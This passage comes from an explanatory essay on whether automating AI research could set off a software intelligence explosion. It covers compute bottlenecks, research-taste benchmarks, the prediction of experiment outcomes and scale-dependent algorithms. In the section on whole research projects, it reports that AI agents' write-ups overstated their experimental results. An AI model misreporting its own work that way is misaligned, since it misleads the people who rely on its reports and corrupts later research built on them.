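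When σ is above 1, Whitfill and Wu find that software explodes if φ + λ > 1, which is the same as the condition r > 1. When σ is exactly 1, labour counts only in proportion to its weight, so the condition becomes φ + αλ > 1. When σ is below 1, fixed compute puts a ceiling on F, and the growth rate can keep rising only if φ > 1, however many researchers there are. In that case human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, just by continuing their work. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible and conclude that an explosion is plausible only if σ is at least 1.

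Davidson objected that they let software multiply the researchers but not the experiments. If it multiplies both, the equation becomes

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(A·K, A·L)^λ

where K and L now stand for the compute that goes to experiments and to running AI researchers. Doubling A doubles both inputs and therefore doubles F, even if the two are perfect complements. Software then grows as A^(φ+λ). With λ = 1, an explosion needs φ only to be above 0, and ideas can get steadily harder to find the whole time. Any value of σ gives the same result, r > 1.

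Whitfill and Wu agreed that this followed if the same advances reduce the compute needed both to run AI and to perform experiments. The advances may not do both equally, because cognitive labour mostly involves running models and experiments mostly involve training them, and software may improve one faster than the other. When Whitfill and Wu modelled the two kinds of efficiency as improving separately, they found that with σ below 1, the slower one holds back the faster, so an explosion requires high enough returns in both. If the efficiency of experiments improves too slowly, the condition for an explosion is again φ > 1.

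Davidson's objection does not apply to their near-frontier version. Better software lets a company get more out of its research compute, but it also makes the frontier model correspondingly more capable, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. Davidson answered that a company could stop advancing the frontier for a while, train models of fixed ability with less and less compute, build up an enormous workforce of them, and only then use that workforce to develop something smarter. The explosion would at first be in the number of AI researchers rather than in their intelligence. It would also depend on whether lessons from models of fixed ability are still useful for bigger ones.

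Cheaper experiments also affect the measurement of σ. If software efficiency doubles every eight months, the price of useful compute has fallen much faster than the rental price of chips, so the companies' move towards compute was a weaker response to prices than it first seemed. After this adjustment, Whitfill and Wu's estimate with total compute drops from 2.58 to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. They regard this as broadly the same result, but it changes the inputs from substitutes to mild complements. The new estimate corresponds to a ρ of about −0.12, which is inside Davidson's preferred range. With equal weights, that value would cap research at around 300 times today's pace if experiments did not get cheaper. The near-frontier estimate hardly changes.

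### Later models and the limits of working in parallel

*Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process*, a later LessWrong post, agrees with Davidson about how to use the formula. The formula describes how inputs combine at one moment, while an explosion depends on whether accumulated ideas make those inputs more productive over time. A ρ of −0.4 would mean that adding labour today does little, but better software could later get more out of the same chips. The post therefore puts the formula inside an equation for growth. The most important unknown, according to the post, is how much new ideas will improve AI researchers, which nobody can yet measure.

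*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives compute an even larger role. It treats experiment compute as the only input to software progress, partly because this seemed plausible and partly because it simplified the model. Adding AI researchers therefore has no effect in the model. Because this assumption rules out a software explosion from the start, the forecast can't be evidence against one.

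Trammell has since identified a limit that would remain even if compute were plentiful. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), he notes that the standard equation sets no limit on what additional researchers can contribute. But no number of today's engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, put them in place and test them, probably several times.

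AI research is hard to speed up by doing more work in parallel, for two reasons. Many of the calculations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, so adding chips allows more runs at once but doesn't shorten any single run. The work of a million AI researchers is also hard to divide and recombine, especially if, as Lambert argued, copies of similar models tend to have similar ideas. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

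Davidson had considered such a limit in 2025, after the "Bob" exchange. He didn't think it would stop an explosion, because it seemed to imply that expanding research in any science becomes pointless beyond a certain size, and that has never happened. Trammell's model avoids this implication because the limit can rise. Better tools, such as software for coordinating teams of AI agents, increase the number of researchers who can usefully work at once. If these tools improve at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual conclusions about an explosion hold. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation speeds up research but doesn't make it accelerate indefinitely.

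An r above 1 is therefore necessary in Trammell's model but not sufficient. He expects AI researchers to be much easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with the same knowledge and share code and results instantly, so full automation might raise the limit a lot at once. Nobody has measured how fast it would rise after that. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as speeding up NanoGPT's training, and the same amount of time. Researchers could then see at what group size extra agents start to duplicate work, and how much that size increases with better coordination tools.

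Experiments could also test more directly whether a shortage of compute holds research back. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they improve the software. Random budgets would avoid the biggest problem with the data from the four companies, where staff, prices and the size of models all changed at once. A trial with people could cover only a small part of the range that matters, because no company can give a human team a thousand times as much cognitive labour per chip, though a trial with AI agents could come much closer.

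## Whether AI can choose good research directions, and how much that is worth

A company that is short of chips can still speed up its research by choosing better experiments. Researchers call this skill research taste. It includes picking questions worth answering, designing experiments to answer them, and interpreting the results.

Proponents and skeptics disagree on two separate questions, whether AI can acquire research taste (the ability to choose good directions) and how many experiments good taste saves. A skeptic could accept that AI will soon choose directions as well as the best people and still expect slow progress, because even the best researchers have to try most ideas to find out whether they work. It is also possible that taste saves many experiments but AI lacks it, in which case the pace of research would depend on the few people who have it.

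### Taste as progress per experiment

The AI Futures Project expects research taste to be the main driver of any software explosion, because gains in coding matter less and less as compute for experiments runs short. Its model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), has three stages. First, AI takes over coding, which lets a company implement experiments faster. Next, AI's taste catches up with that of the best human researcher, and human researchers become unnecessary. In the last stage, AI's taste goes beyond the human range.

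The model multiplies two quantities:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Throughput is how many experiments a company gets through in a given time, and taste is how much progress it gets from each. In the standard equation, this product takes the place of F^λ:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · taste · throughput

Suppose software efficiency doubles every eight months and throughput is fixed. If taste then doubles, each experiment yields twice as much, and the next doubling of software efficiency takes four months. Doubling the number of researchers instead would give a speedup of only 40%, according to the formula that Davidson and Epoch AI argued over, with equal weights and ρ = −0.2.

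A single jump in research taste isn't enough to keep progress accelerating. If β is 1, progress becomes twice as hard each time software doubles, so if a jump in taste cuts the doubling time from eight months to four, the next doubling takes eight months again. For progress to keep accelerating, taste has to more than double each time software does. If taste grows 2.8-fold each time, successive doublings take 4, 2.8 and 2 months, whereas if it grows 1.4-fold, they take 4, 5.7 and 8 months.

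The AI Futures Project calls the accelerating case a taste-only singularity, because it requires neither more compute nor better coding. In general, it happens if m is greater than β, where m is the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. The ratio m/β therefore plays the same role as r. With Eli Lifland's parameters, the model gives a 38% chance of a taste-only singularity. The project says only some of its parameters are based on data and the others are intuitive guesses.

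METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) treats research taste and software engineering as one skill. It can forecast when AI will automate research, but not how fast progress would be afterwards. In the AI Futures model, that speed depends on superhuman taste.

### AI on whole research projects

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether AI could invent a training method as good as one people had recently published. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The AI agents had never seen it, and they spent thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results.

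A published success is a demanding standard, since research groups also try many methods that fail and never publish them. A skilled person starting from the same point might also have failed to match that success. But the overstated write-ups are a problem whatever the standard, because an AI that misjudges its own results will base later experiments on its mistakes.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike its training data. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and graphics chips for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original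 papers then graded the results as they would conference submissions.

The agents did all the engineering. They debugged their computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. But the researchers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents mainly failed in how they followed up their first ideas, which the authors said resembled their own early approaches. The agents tested those ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and gave up on the ambitious ideas within ten hours. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats instead of starting again. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, nearly all the same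 failures appeared.

The sample was only two projects. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. The graders had also spent months on questions that the agents had days to answer. Kirgis and colleagues add that nobody knows how much frontier AI development depends on open-ended research and how much on improving a well-defined score. If Patel is right that most of it is improving a well-defined score, the agents' failures matter less for a software explosion.

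Owen and Bye's group at Epoch AI has since found that two newer models did better on its test without fully solving it, but those models already knew about the human method. Epoch AI also tests models on its own staff's regular work, which includes planning research projects. In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average score of 65%. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that the successors to those two models still didn't meet the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. METR's update of the same month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concluded that AI's research abilities were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

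### Choosing experiments for a fixed goal

AI does much better when someone else has chosen the problem. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separated research taste from coding by splitting the work between two agents. The model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second agent, the same for everyone, wrote the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, a chip for training AI. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two attempting each of the eight tasks, and the best expert attempt on each task served as the baseline.

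Jaffe and Sherburn measured taste as a multiplier on compute. If an expert needs 40 hours of chip time to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

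The quality of the models' final results has improved much more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. Both trends can be true because later experiments usually add less than early ones. A slightly better method can match in 20 hours the result an expert needed 40 hours to reach, but finish only slightly ahead. The multiplier measures the time saved in reaching the expert's result, so it would overstate the benefit if models then got stuck.

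The tasks also suited AI because each had a clear score, gave quick feedback and needed little computing power. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be chance, and the experts the model was compared with had been able to see their scores.

The models also judged evidence less well than the strongest experts. Those experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. Misjudging how much a result showed also caused many of the problems in the projects that Kirgis and colleagues studied.

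None of the 540 official AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the research literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, so the test doesn't show that people are more inventive. Good tuning and new combinations of known methods were enough to win.

In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six AI models read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed 415 small follow-up experiments. Before any experiment was run, the models forecast the results and ranked their own proposals. Other AI agents then attempted all 415, regardless of rank, and AI auditors judged them.

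The auditors and AI novelty judges rated 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new, and 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in non-obvious ways. The models were worse at picking their best proposals. Their first choice matched the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would have, but Kanke found no evidence that it did better than the experiment the model had written down first. Since AI also did the judging, the figures for value are less certain than those for whether an experiment worked.

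Evidence on whether companies let AI choose research directions is mixed. Kanke cites a METR assessment that found no evidence that any of four frontier companies relied on AI to set research agendas or decide budgets. But The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Anthropic has said people make only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions. Both can be true if AI makes many small decisions and people make the few large ones. In that case, the number of decisions each makes is a poor measure of who determines the pace of progress.

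### Predicting which ideas will work

A researcher who could predict an experiment's result wouldn't need to run it. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues gave an AI system pairs of research ideas and asked which had worked better. Their system chose correctly in 77% of 1,585 cases, while ordinary models such as OpenAI's o3 did no better than guessing.

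They also recruited 25 human experts for a harder set of 45 pairs. Groups of five experts spent over 45 minutes in total on each prediction and were right 48.9% of the time, against 64.4% for the system. That is 22 correct answers against 29, so the size of the lead is uncertain. On unpublished ideas, the system was right 63.6% of the time. Chan and colleagues cite this work as evidence that AI can sometimes predict better than experts which ideas will succeed. If specialists can't beat chance on such pairs, human research taste may be easier to match than it seems, or may consist mostly of skills this test doesn't measure.

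In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose between AI safety research proposals and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another about 77% of the time. Nobody carried out the proposed research, so the models might have been right in some cases where they disagreed with the researchers.

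In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five models to predict how 269 AI-generated ideas would change the scores on eight standard machine learning tasks. The models had to predict the size of each change as well as its direction. Opus 5.5 got the direction right 82% of the time, and its predictions explained about half of the variation in results (an R² of 0.49). The weakest model, Kimi K3, got the direction right 69% of the time and had an R² of 0.13. All five models underestimated large changes.

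Those figures allow a rough estimate of how many experiments taste could save. If predictions and results follow a normal distribution, the idea a model ranks highest brings, on average, a fraction √R² of the gain from the best idea. For Opus 5.5 that is 70%. If it ranked 100 ideas, running only its top choice would do about as well as running 16 random ones and keeping the best. For Kimi K3 the equivalent is about three. Real savings would probably be smaller, because Bansal and colleagues had asked for half of the ideas to make the score worse, and it is harder to choose among ideas that are all meant to help.

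Companies may also predict results better than these tests suggest, because they keep records of their own experiments. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) draws on over 2,600 experimental records from nine research environments. Records of training experiments on three model families reduced the loss from choosing the wrong experiment on a fourth, Qwen3, by 78%. Adding such knowledge could improve the ranking of ideas more than switching to a different model.

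However, models have improved slowly at prediction without experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn found that models had closed half of the gap between a naive guess and the best possible prediction, and on the current trend would not close 90% of it until 2030. Models do even worse on science in general. According to *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), GPT-5.4 picked the right mechanism behind a future advance 79.2% of the time but did no better than chance at predicting whether an advance would happen.

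### Whether skill at coding carries over

AI learned to code partly by practising on problems that a computer could check. Commenters on Lambert's 2025 Interconnects essay discussed whether AI would also learn research taste, the ability to choose good research directions. One reader, who thought a rapid software explosion likely, granted that an AI able to do all the coding would still lack taste. *AI 2027* assumed that people working without AI's help would need about five more years to turn such an AI into a complete AI researcher. The reader thought three to ten years much more likely than 30, since the field had gone from AlexNet to GPT-4 in about ten.

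The reader also suggested ways to train research taste directly. Developers could reward a model when its insight improves a small training run, or have it practise forecasting experimental results. The reader added that many of AI's existing abilities had carried over from rather different training.

Lambert replied that the current gains didn't necessarily produce better logic, scientific reasoning or intuition, and that past increases in research speed had come more from compute than from ability. He told another reader that AI could generate better ideas than people if it generated enough of them, but that the ideas would be useless if it couldn't tell which were good.

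Later evidence partly supports the reader. The models in Jaffe and Sherburn's tests became better at designing experiments as their general ability rose, possibly without any training aimed at taste. Wen and colleagues' system shows that prediction can be trained, since it did well when the best ordinary models did no better than guessing. But Kanke found that models couldn't reliably pick out their own best experiments, which fits Lambert's warning.

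In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), a conversation published in September, three AI researchers disagreed about what might still be missing. Patel asked them for the most likely technical reason the world might not have superintelligence in 2036, so their answers are the best objections they could think of rather than forecasts.

Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of Zyphra, imagined AI that masters everything people put into a benchmark but never generalises far beyond it. Such an AI could pursue almost any research goal that people had turned into a score, but would depend on them to set new ones. Millidge thought this unlikely because reinforcement learning already produces some generalisation. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines and a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed that this scenario was possible but considered judgment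 more important. He said models can't check their own work well enough, so research stays limited by whatever they do worst. That would hold AI back even when people supply the goal.

Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, asked how far today's recipe for building AI is from the best learner that could run on a chip. If it is very far, an enormous number of AI researchers might keep refining that recipe when they needed a different one. Choosing when to abandon an approach also takes research taste, which a test with a fixed goal can hardly measure.

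### What faster gains in taste would mean

Jaffe and Sherburn put their measurements of research taste into the AI Futures model. With Daniel Kokotajlo's parameters from August 2026, taste doubles roughly every eight points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and 51% of simulations produce a taste-only singularity. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, taste doubled every 4.6 points. Using that rate in the model raises the share to 88% and moves the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028.

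A rough calculation shows how sensitive the result is to these estimates. With Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 4.5 points per doubling of effective compute, m is about 0.56 if taste doubles every eight points and about 0.98 if it doubles every 4.6 points. If λ = 1, β is 1/r. The image-recognition estimate of 1.4 for r makes β about 0.71, so progress would slow down with the lower value of m and accelerate with the higher one. Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 0.96 for OpenAI makes β about 1.04, so progress would slow down with either value. Whether progress accelerates therefore also depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find, which is still disputed.

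The rate is also uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from 3.1 to 8.8 points, which includes Kokotajlo's figure, and the trend is less than a year old. Jaffe and Sherburn tested AI only on designing experiments, so they had to assume that it is improving as quickly at choosing problems. If it is improving more slowly at choosing problems, 88% is too high.

They also added research taste to the model by Cunningham and colleagues. If AI directs every experiment and people receive none of the research budget, the feedback loop sustains itself over most of the plausible range for the return to better AI researchers. If a third of the budget still goes to people, the loop sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

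## Whether discoveries made in small experiments hold in large training runs

The experiments in Jaffe and Sherburn's test of research taste used a tiny fraction of the compute that a frontier model needs. Skill at such small experiments speeds up frontier AI only if the ideas that work best in them also work best in the largest training runs. If they do, the compute for one frontier run is enough for a thousand experiments at a thousandth of its size, and automated researchers could make rapid progress on a fixed stock of chips. If they often don't, each promising idea needs a test near frontier scale before a company can rely on it, and those tests would be the scarce input, as in Whitfill and Wu's more pessimistic estimate.

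Software efficiency rose quickly while the compute used to train notable models grew about fourfold a year. If some ideas help only in large runs, part of that rise came from growing compute, and that part would stop if compute stopped growing.

### How an improvement can depend on scale

Some algorithmic changes save the same proportion of compute in runs of any size. Others, called scale-dependent improvements, save a larger proportion in larger runs and may save nothing or do harm in small ones.

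Researchers usually compare training methods by loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Loss falls as training compute C rises, but never below a floor, because no model can predict text perfectly:

loss = floor + a · C^(−α)

A larger α means loss falls faster as compute grows. Suppose an old method has an α of 0.05, a new one has an α of 0.06, and both reach the same loss with one unit of compute. To match the loss the new method reaches with C units, the old method needs C^(0.06/0.05), or C^1.2, units, so the new method is C^0.2 times as efficient.

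| Compute used by the new method | Compute the old method would need | Efficiency of the new method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.00025 | 0.25 times |
| 1 | 1 | Equal |
| 10 | 16 | 1.6 times |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 4 times |
| 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 10 times |

A researcher who tried the new method only in the smallest run would reject it. Trying it at two sizes would show that its loss falls faster as compute grows, but the difference is small. Each tenfold increase in compute removes 12.9% of the loss above the floor with the new method and 10.9% with the old one.

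Suppose a company adopts the new method at one unit of compute, then makes its training runs 100,000 times larger over several years. Anyone who compares its latest model with the old method will measure a tenfold gain in software efficiency, even though nobody has had a new idea since the company adopted the new method.

### Where the measured progress came from

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for signs of this in the history of language models. They started from Anson Ho and colleagues' estimate, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

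One set of ablation experiments changed one part of a small transformer at a time and measured how much compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Their gains also overlapped, so that together with the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, an older design, they reduced compute by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Even with published estimates for innovations the experiments didn't test, the total reduction at small scale was less than 100-fold.

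They then trained models of many sizes to compare their scaling slopes, α. An early-style transformer and a modern one had almost the same slope, 0.089 and 0.093, so the refinements made since 2017 help about equally at every scale. The LSTM's slope was only 0.067. The modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching a fairly high loss and 29 times as efficient at reaching a lower one.

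The other scale-dependent change was a new rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a rule that favoured bigger models. In 2022 the Chinchilla study found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues used the published formulas to calculate the benefit of switching to the new rule, rather than measuring it.

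When the results are extrapolated to the compute of notable models in 2023, the move to the transformer accounts for a factor of 352, the new rule for 3.7, and everything else for 2.6. Together these multiply to about 3,360. The first two, which depend on scale, make up 88% of that total in logarithmic terms. Ho's figure of 22,000 is about 6.5 times as large. Better training data, better ways of splitting text into pieces, many small innovations, or errors in the measured slopes could explain the gap. The study doesn't cover reasoning models or anything else that came after 2023.

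The difference in slope is well measured within the range of the experiments, but extrapolating beyond that range is fragile. The largest model had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the 2023 figure is for about 100,000 times as much compute as the LSTM runs used. If the gap between the slopes were 25% smaller or larger, with the small-scale results kept as measured, the total could be as low as 485 or as high as 35,860. An earlier version of the paper put it above 20,000, which would have left almost nothing to explain. Researchers have also spent far less effort on scaling LSTMs than transformers, so a better-tuned LSTM might have done better in large runs.

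The finding that a few scale-dependent changes dominate is more robust, since it holds under all these variations. It may even understate how much they dominate. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (James Tillman, August 2026) gives the example of mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. Gundlach and colleagues credit this design with a constant twofold gain. Tillman cites two studies that found sevenfold and twentyfold gains in much larger runs, and in both the gain was still growing with compute.

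In his 2024 study, Ho had tested for changing slopes and judged their effect negligible. But he inferred the slopes from the published results of many different models, a much less direct method than training two designs side by side. He has since changed his mind, writing in a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI that scale dependence probably explains a large part of measured progress, along with better data. He also noted that AI had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which scale dependence alone can't explain.

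### What would stop if compute stopped growing

If past efficiency gains came largely from running a few good ideas at ever larger scale, human researchers achieved less than the record suggests, and estimates of r based on that record are too high. Gundlach and colleagues infer that limits on compute could substantially slow progress in algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version in which capability equals min(A, T) · T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms then help only until A reaches T, so with T fixed, capability cannot exceed T², however many researchers are at work.

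Ho saw two errors in the existing estimates of r. They assumed that software efficiency tripled each year, while his best guess was a tenfold increase, which made r too low. They also attributed gains from larger training runs to researchers, which made r too high. On balance, he came to see a software explosion as less likely than before, but still possible. He estimated that if AI research were automated, there would be about a 15% chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year.

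Davidson had already allowed for this in his estimate of 1.2 for r. He multiplied by 9/16 because a fixed stock of chips offers no new scales to exploit. The 16 is the doubling time, in months, that OpenAI found for image recognition by tracking the compute needed to match one old model, AlexNet.

Tillman found a similar fraction for language models. Using the earlier version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues, he calculated that efficiency doubled about every 7 months with the actual growth in compute, but would have doubled only every 13 months if every training run had used 10^18 operations. The ratio of 7 to 13 is 0.54, and Davidson's fraction was 0.56. A correction of that size would lower Ho and Whitfill's estimate for OpenAI from 0.96 to about 0.5, and their paper-based estimate for language models from 1.89 to about 1.

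Neither fraction describes a software explosion very well, because in an explosion compute would stay fixed at the frontier. OpenAI measured the compute needed to match AlexNet, which fell 44-fold in seven years, so its method tested later algorithms in smaller and smaller runs, where scale-dependent ideas do worst. A run of 10^18 operations is also very small by today's standards. A transformer discovered on a large, fixed stock of chips would have delivered its large-scale gain at once. But Tillman's 13-month doubling time also depends almost entirely on the transformer. Without it, the doubling time would be far longer, and nobody can count on another discovery of that size.

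In Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (18 November 2026), Tillman and Davidson discussed what automated researchers with small experiment budgets could do if breakthroughs like the transformer pay off only at large scale. Eight days later, in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Davidson conceded that such algorithms do cut against one, but argued that the effect is small if companies measure progress the way he thinks they do.

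He gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with the 2025 algorithms would have taken 10^26 operations, so the efficiency gain appears to be 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of growing compute, the company should train the new algorithms at the 2025 scale and ask how much compute the old ones would need to match that smaller model. If they would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations, the true gain is 2.5-fold. The correction is modest because only one year's growth in compute affects the comparison, whereas a comparison with LSTMs includes many years of growth.

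In Gundlach and colleagues' measurements, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows roughly as C^0.39, so tripling compute raises it by a factor of about 1.5. If the advantage of each year's algorithms over the last year's grew as steeply with compute, the 3.3-fold gain in Davidson's example would shrink to 2.2-fold and r would fall by about a third. Few years bring a change like the transformer, so a smaller correction is more plausible. With Davidson's own numbers, r falls by about a quarter.

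A reduction of a quarter could still matter, because it would lower an r of 1.2 to 0.9, which is below 1. Davidson's argument also applies only to estimates that compare each model with a recent predecessor. The published values of r for language models rely on Ho's 2024 study, which covers more than a decade of growing compute. Davidson is guessing how companies make the comparison, and he wants them to publish the figures that would settle the question.

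Tillman thinks scale dependence could also make an explosion more likely. If each level of compute has its own set of possible improvements, the set at larger scales could be much richer than any researchers have explored so far. An explosion that began when training runs used 10^32 operations might draw on ideas that don't work at 10^27. This weakens forecasts on both sides because it makes past returns a poorer guide to future ones.

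Whether small-scale discoveries hold in large training runs also matters for policy. Tillman argues that capping the size of training runs would hold AI back for longer than the usual estimates imply, with less need to also restrict research. But a policy that let compute grow while trying to suppress new algorithms would probably fail. In a large enough run, even a badly built transformer easily beats an LSTM, so somebody would notice the better architecture.

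### How well small runs predict large ones

Proponents expect automated researchers to extrapolate from small training runs to large ones, as OpenAI did when it predicted GPT-4's loss. But OpenAI was predicting how one training recipe would scale, whereas choosing between two recipes requires predicting which will have the lower loss in a large run.

The transformer is an encouraging case because small experiments can reveal its advantage. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight older GPUs, which was enough to show that the transformer was ahead and that its lead was growing. They knew in advance which designs to compare, but a team of automated researchers could run many comparisons of that size.

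Kaplan's rule shows how small experiments can mislead. His team derived it from experiments with models that were too small, and the field took two years to correct it. According to Tillman, the old and new rules do about equally well at 10^20 operations, but the new one is at least ten times as efficient at frontier scale. A direct comparison at 10^20 operations would therefore have given researchers no reason to switch.

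Skeptics have other evidence that small experiments can be a poor guide to large training runs. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, researchers at the University of Chicago report that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. Other ideas fail at small scale but work at large scale. Rewarding a model for correct answers does little if it almost never gets one right, so this method, which is behind today's reasoning models, would probably have looked useless on GPT-2.

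Tests published in 2026 give mixed results. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fitted a formula to models with 14 and 30 million parameters and used it to predict the loss of models with 60 to 600 million. The typical error was about 8%, compared with 5% on the models used for fitting. Loss changes so slowly with compute that, on the transformer curve that Gundlach and colleagues measured, an 8% error in loss corresponds to roughly a four- to sixfold difference in compute. Most single innovations reduce the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Comparisons between methods can be more accurate if the formula errs in the same direction for both.

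*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) is more pessimistic. It cites a survey that found published scaling formulas hard to reproduce, and unreliable when based on small models. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared post-training methods and found that their ranking changes with model size. A company that chose its method by testing on a small model could therefore pick the wrong one for a large model.

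None of these tests comes close to frontier scale, and companies have private records of which small-scale results held up. A fixed stock of chips would also help in one way, by keeping the largest possible run the same size. Researchers could then learn from each run of that size which kinds of small experiment had predicted its results, instead of extrapolating to a new scale every year.

Researchers could also look for different ideas. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the field may have found so many scale-dependent improvements because compute was growing and companies wanted methods that would exploit it. If compute were fixed, researchers would have more reason to seek methods that get more out of runs of the present size, as university groups already do. The record on small runs isn't encouraging. Their efficiency has risen about 1.5-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold at the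 frontier, but the companies with the most money and researchers were mostly working on large runs.

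## Whether AI can keep improving without new data from the world

Growing compute explains only part of the measured progress in AI software. Much of the rest may have come from better training data, most of which people wrote. Automated researchers confined to a data centre could run out of human writing worth adding, and human experts can't write model answers for an AI that knows more than they do. Skeptics also worry that such an AI could check its progress only with the tests it had, so its scores might keep rising while its abilities outside the data centre barely changed.

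### How much of the progress came from data

Anson Ho's estimate of tenfold software progress a year implies that DeepSeek-V3 was about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho finds this hard to believe because the two models have fairly similar designs. He thinks better data explains much of the gain, and draws on Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Companies once trained on raw web pages, but they now filter the pages heavily, add text written by other models, and favour material close to the tasks they want their models to do.

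Training a model on another model's output can save a lot of compute. DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate the larger BERT, kept 97% of BERT's abilities with 3% of the training compute. But that 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, and a company at the frontier has no better model to imitate. Ho is also unsure that imitation explains the measured progress, since some studies tried to exclude models trained this way and still found very fast progress. Millidge thought in 2025 that algorithms had begun to contribute more than in 2022–2024, partly through reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning also depended on data, which had made models good enough to find some right answers by themselves.

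In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, from Dwarkesh Podcast, Princeton student Jerry Han and Dwarkesh Patel tried to separate the effects of better data and better algorithms. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked a published recipe for building a model and a public dataset, then trained small models on combinations of the two. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. Moving from the 2019 data to the 2025 data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold. Moving from GPT-2's recipe to that of OLMo 2, a recent open model, cut it 3.7-fold. Data therefore contributed 3.6 doublings of efficiency and the recipe 1.9, which puts data's share of the total at about two thirds.

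The 2019 dataset held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The 2025 dataset drew on scrapes of the whole web, filtered by a trained classifier to keep text likely to improve a model.

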